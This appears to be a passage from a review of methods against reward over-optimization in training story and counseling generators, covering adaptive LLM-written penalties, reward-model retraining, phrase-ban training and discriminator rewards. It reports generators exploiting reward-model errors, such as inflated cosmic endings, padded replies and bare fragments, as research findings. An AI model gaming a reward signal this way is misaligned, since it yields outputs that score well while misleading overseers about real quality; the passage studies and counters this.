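Baldo and colleagues kept LitBench's reward model as it was and subtracted points for bad habits as they appeared. A story that triggers $n$ of the penalties on the current list earns

$$R = r - \lambda n,$$

where $r$ is the reward model's score and $\lambda$ is the cost of each penalty, which Baldo and colleagues set at 0.5.

Every five steps, the language model GLM 5.2 reviews 32 recent stories, two from each of 16 prompts, and their scores. It looks for flaws in the higher-scoring stories that the lower-scoring ones don't have. It can add one penalty at a time, and only with evidence from at least two prompts. A second check rejects penalties that duplicate an existing one. A smaller language model then checks every new story against the whole list of penalties. A penalty is removed when no story in a step triggers it, but it can return later.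 For example, a penalty for excessive length was added at step 25 and again at step 45.

In the earlier example of four stories about a lost dog, the reward model gave story C 1.2 points too many for its cosmic ending. Suppose the list first contains a penalty for cosmic scale and later one for sentimental epilogues, and only story C triggers either.

| Story | Value to readers | Score | Advantage, no penalty | Advantage, one penalty | Advantage, two penalties |
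|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 2.0 | +0.20 | +0.33 | +0.45 |
| B | 1.6 | 1.6 | −0.20 | −0.08 | +0.05 |
| C | 1.0 | 2.2 | +0.40 | +0.03 | −0.35 |
| D | 1.4 | 1.4 | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.15 |

One penalty lowers story C's reward to 1.7, still slightly above the group's average, so training continues to reinforce it. Two penalties lower it to 1.2, and training then correctly makes story C less likely and story B more likely. The right penalty here would be 1.2 points, but the method doesn't estimate how large the reward model's error is. With $\lambda$ at 0.5, correcting a large error takes several penalties, while even one penalty may overcorrect a small error.

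A penalty also has to be added in time, because once every story in a group has the cosmic ending, the penalty lowers all their scores equally and has no effect. Checking for new habits every few training steps makes it more likely that some stories without the habit remain for comparison.

After 200 steps, the generator trained with penalties scored 60.5 on EQ-Bench Creative Writing v3, compared with 54.8 for the one trained on the reward model's score alone. Their best checkpoints scored 62.1 and 58.9, respectively. Late in training, the generator trained with penalties had a lower average score from the reward model (10.93 against 12.19), as one would expect if the penalties kept it from exploiting the reward model's errors.

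The main doubt is that the penalties may have trained the generator to avoid exactly what GLM 5.2 marks down, because GLM 5.2 both wrote the penalties and graded the stories. In the parallel experiment on clinical counseling, two other graders confirmed the advantage, and at the final step they found a larger one than GLM 5.2 did. The story experiment had one run of each kind, one grader and no human readers.

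The penalties address over-optimization as it happens, and they can target the garbled text and inflated endings that forum votes did little to rule out. They affect repetition less directly. GLM 5.2 can detect a theme shared by many stories, but its instructions require each penalty to describe a flaw that a judge can find in a single story. The changing list partly makes up for this. A habit is no longer penalized after it disappears but is penalized again if it returns, so the penalty depends partly on how common the habit is. The method can act only on behaviour that has already appeared, and checking every story takes additional compute.

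### Why retraining on known exploits wasn't enough

If the reward model's errors are known, correcting it once seems simpler. Baldo and colleagues tried this for counseling. They took replies that triggered no penalty and that the original reward model had scored in its top quarter. They paired each with a reply to the same conversation that triggered at least one penalty. They then added these roughly 15,000 new pairs to the original 30,000 or so and trained a new reward model.

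Its accuracy on the test set barely changed, from 78.48% to 78.61%. When they trained a counselor on the new score alone, quality again rose and then fell while the score kept rising. In a further run with penalties, most of the faults were new. The first reward model had encouraged padded replies full of explanation, while one new fault with the second was ending a conversation with a bare fragment such as "Night."

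The 15,000 pairs taught the new reward model that certain kinds of padding were bad, but they contained few examples of what the counselor would do next. The same problem could affect StoryReward, or a vote-trained model retrained on votes for machine stories. A fixed set of machine stories covers the habits of the generators that wrote it, and reinforcement learning then produces a generator with different habits. Nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with stories, and one failed round of retraining doesn't show that several rounds would fail. But collecting readers' votes on new stories for each round would be much slower than asking a language model for a new penalty.

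### Training against listed phrases

Other repairs don't use the reward model. Paech and colleagues, who compiled lists of overused phrases by comparing machine text with human text, also developed a way to keep those phrases out of a generator's output. When a listed phrase appears during generation, their software goes back to the phrase's first token, makes that token less likely and samples again. This can block a phrase completely, but with long lists it cuts generation speed by 69% to 96%.

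They therefore use the corrections as training data. One example breaks off after "Once upon a time, Princess". The rejected continuation is "Elara", and the acceptable ones include "Nadia" and "Freya". If $z_c$ is the number that the model computes for an acceptable next token and $z_r$ the number for the rejected one, the main part of the loss for that alternative is

$$\ell_c = \log\left(1 + e^{\,m - (z_c - z_r)}\right).$$

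Training lowers this by raising $z_c$ relative to $z_r$. The weight on this term falls to zero as the gap approaches the margin $m$, so the term stops widening the gap once it reaches $m$. The default margin is 2, and a gap of that size makes "Nadia" $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as likely as "Elara". Two other terms keep the numbers for all tokens close to their original values, but let the tokens in the example move more than the rest of the vocabulary.

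This training removed 92% of pattern occurrences from Gemma 3 12B's writing with a list of 2,000 patterns, 90% with 4,000 and 83% with 8,000. GPT-5's rating of the writing stayed within about a point of the original 67.8. Direct preference optimization on the same examples removed 81% to 82% of occurrences but lowered the rating to between 54.6 and 63.0. The larger Llama 3.3 70B tended to degrade under this kind of training. Paech and colleagues changed only its output layer and removed 66% of occurrences. Language models gave all the quality ratings, and Paech and colleagues leave human ratings to future work.

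The method targets repeated wording, which a reward model that scores single stories can't detect. It compares the generator's output as a whole with human writing, so a run on Baldo and colleagues' overtrained generator would probably put "galactic" on the list. But removing the word wouldn't remove the cosmic plots, and the model may start overusing other words, as happened with names when Mozo Quesada and colleagues banned the common ones. The method also doesn't change the reward model. If a developer trains on its score afterwards, the old phrases can return whenever they appear in high-scoring stories, so the phrase training should probably come after reinforcement learning.

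### Human stories as demonstrations

Researchers can also use votes on human stories to choose examples for a generator to imitate. *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026) selected 25,000 high-scoring stories from WritingPrompts for training. Plain imitation made Llama 3.1 8B write worse stories, which lost coherence and fell into loops, so the researchers used the human stories differently.

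They trained a second model, called a discriminator, alongside the generator. It estimates the probability $D$ that a story is human, and it keeps learning from the generator's latest stories. A language model also judges whether each new story is better than the human story for the same prompt. The reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} D & \text{if the judge picks the new story,} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

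A story that wins with a $D$ of 0.6 earns 0.6, and a very human-looking story that loses earns nothing.

This reward depends on what else the generator writes. For a feature that appears in a share $\rho$ of human stories and a share $\pi$ of the generator's, a discriminator that knows only that feature would ideally estimate

$$D = \frac{\rho}{\rho + \pi}.$$

Suppose 10% of human stories have an ominous tone. If half the generator's stories do too, an ominous story gets a $D$ of only 0.17. As the generator's share falls to 10%, $D$ rises to 0.5, the value for any tone equally common in generated and human stories. The discriminator therefore discourages overuse without banning the tone, which a fixed Bradley-Terry score can't do.

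In the experiment, the generator's win rate against human stories rose from 2% to 22%, as judged by GPT-5.5, which was not the judge used in training. Training on the judge alone gave a slightly higher win rate, but more than half of those stories were ominous and about 30% were overwritten, compared with nearly none from the other methods. Restricting how far the generator could move from its starting point was a weaker remedy, because it kept the stories only somewhat closer to human ones and limited the gain in win rate.

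The discriminator also uses shortcuts. When Damani and colleagues gave it complete stories, it relied on length, and the generator's stories swung between long and short. They had to switch to summaries of plot, style and tone, which made training steadier, but the generator isn't penalized for stock phrases that the summaries leave out. The method rewards the generator for matching the habits of popular forum stories as well as their strengths.

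The generator still loses 78% of its comparisons with human stories, so it also isn't a strong writer, and again no people judged the results. Damani and colleagues didn't use a vote-trained reward model, but such a model could replace the judge if it were used to check whether the new story scores higher than the human story for the same prompt. The check would fail if the model scored all machine stories too high or too low, so the model would first need to be calibrated against readers' blind comparisons of human and machine stories.
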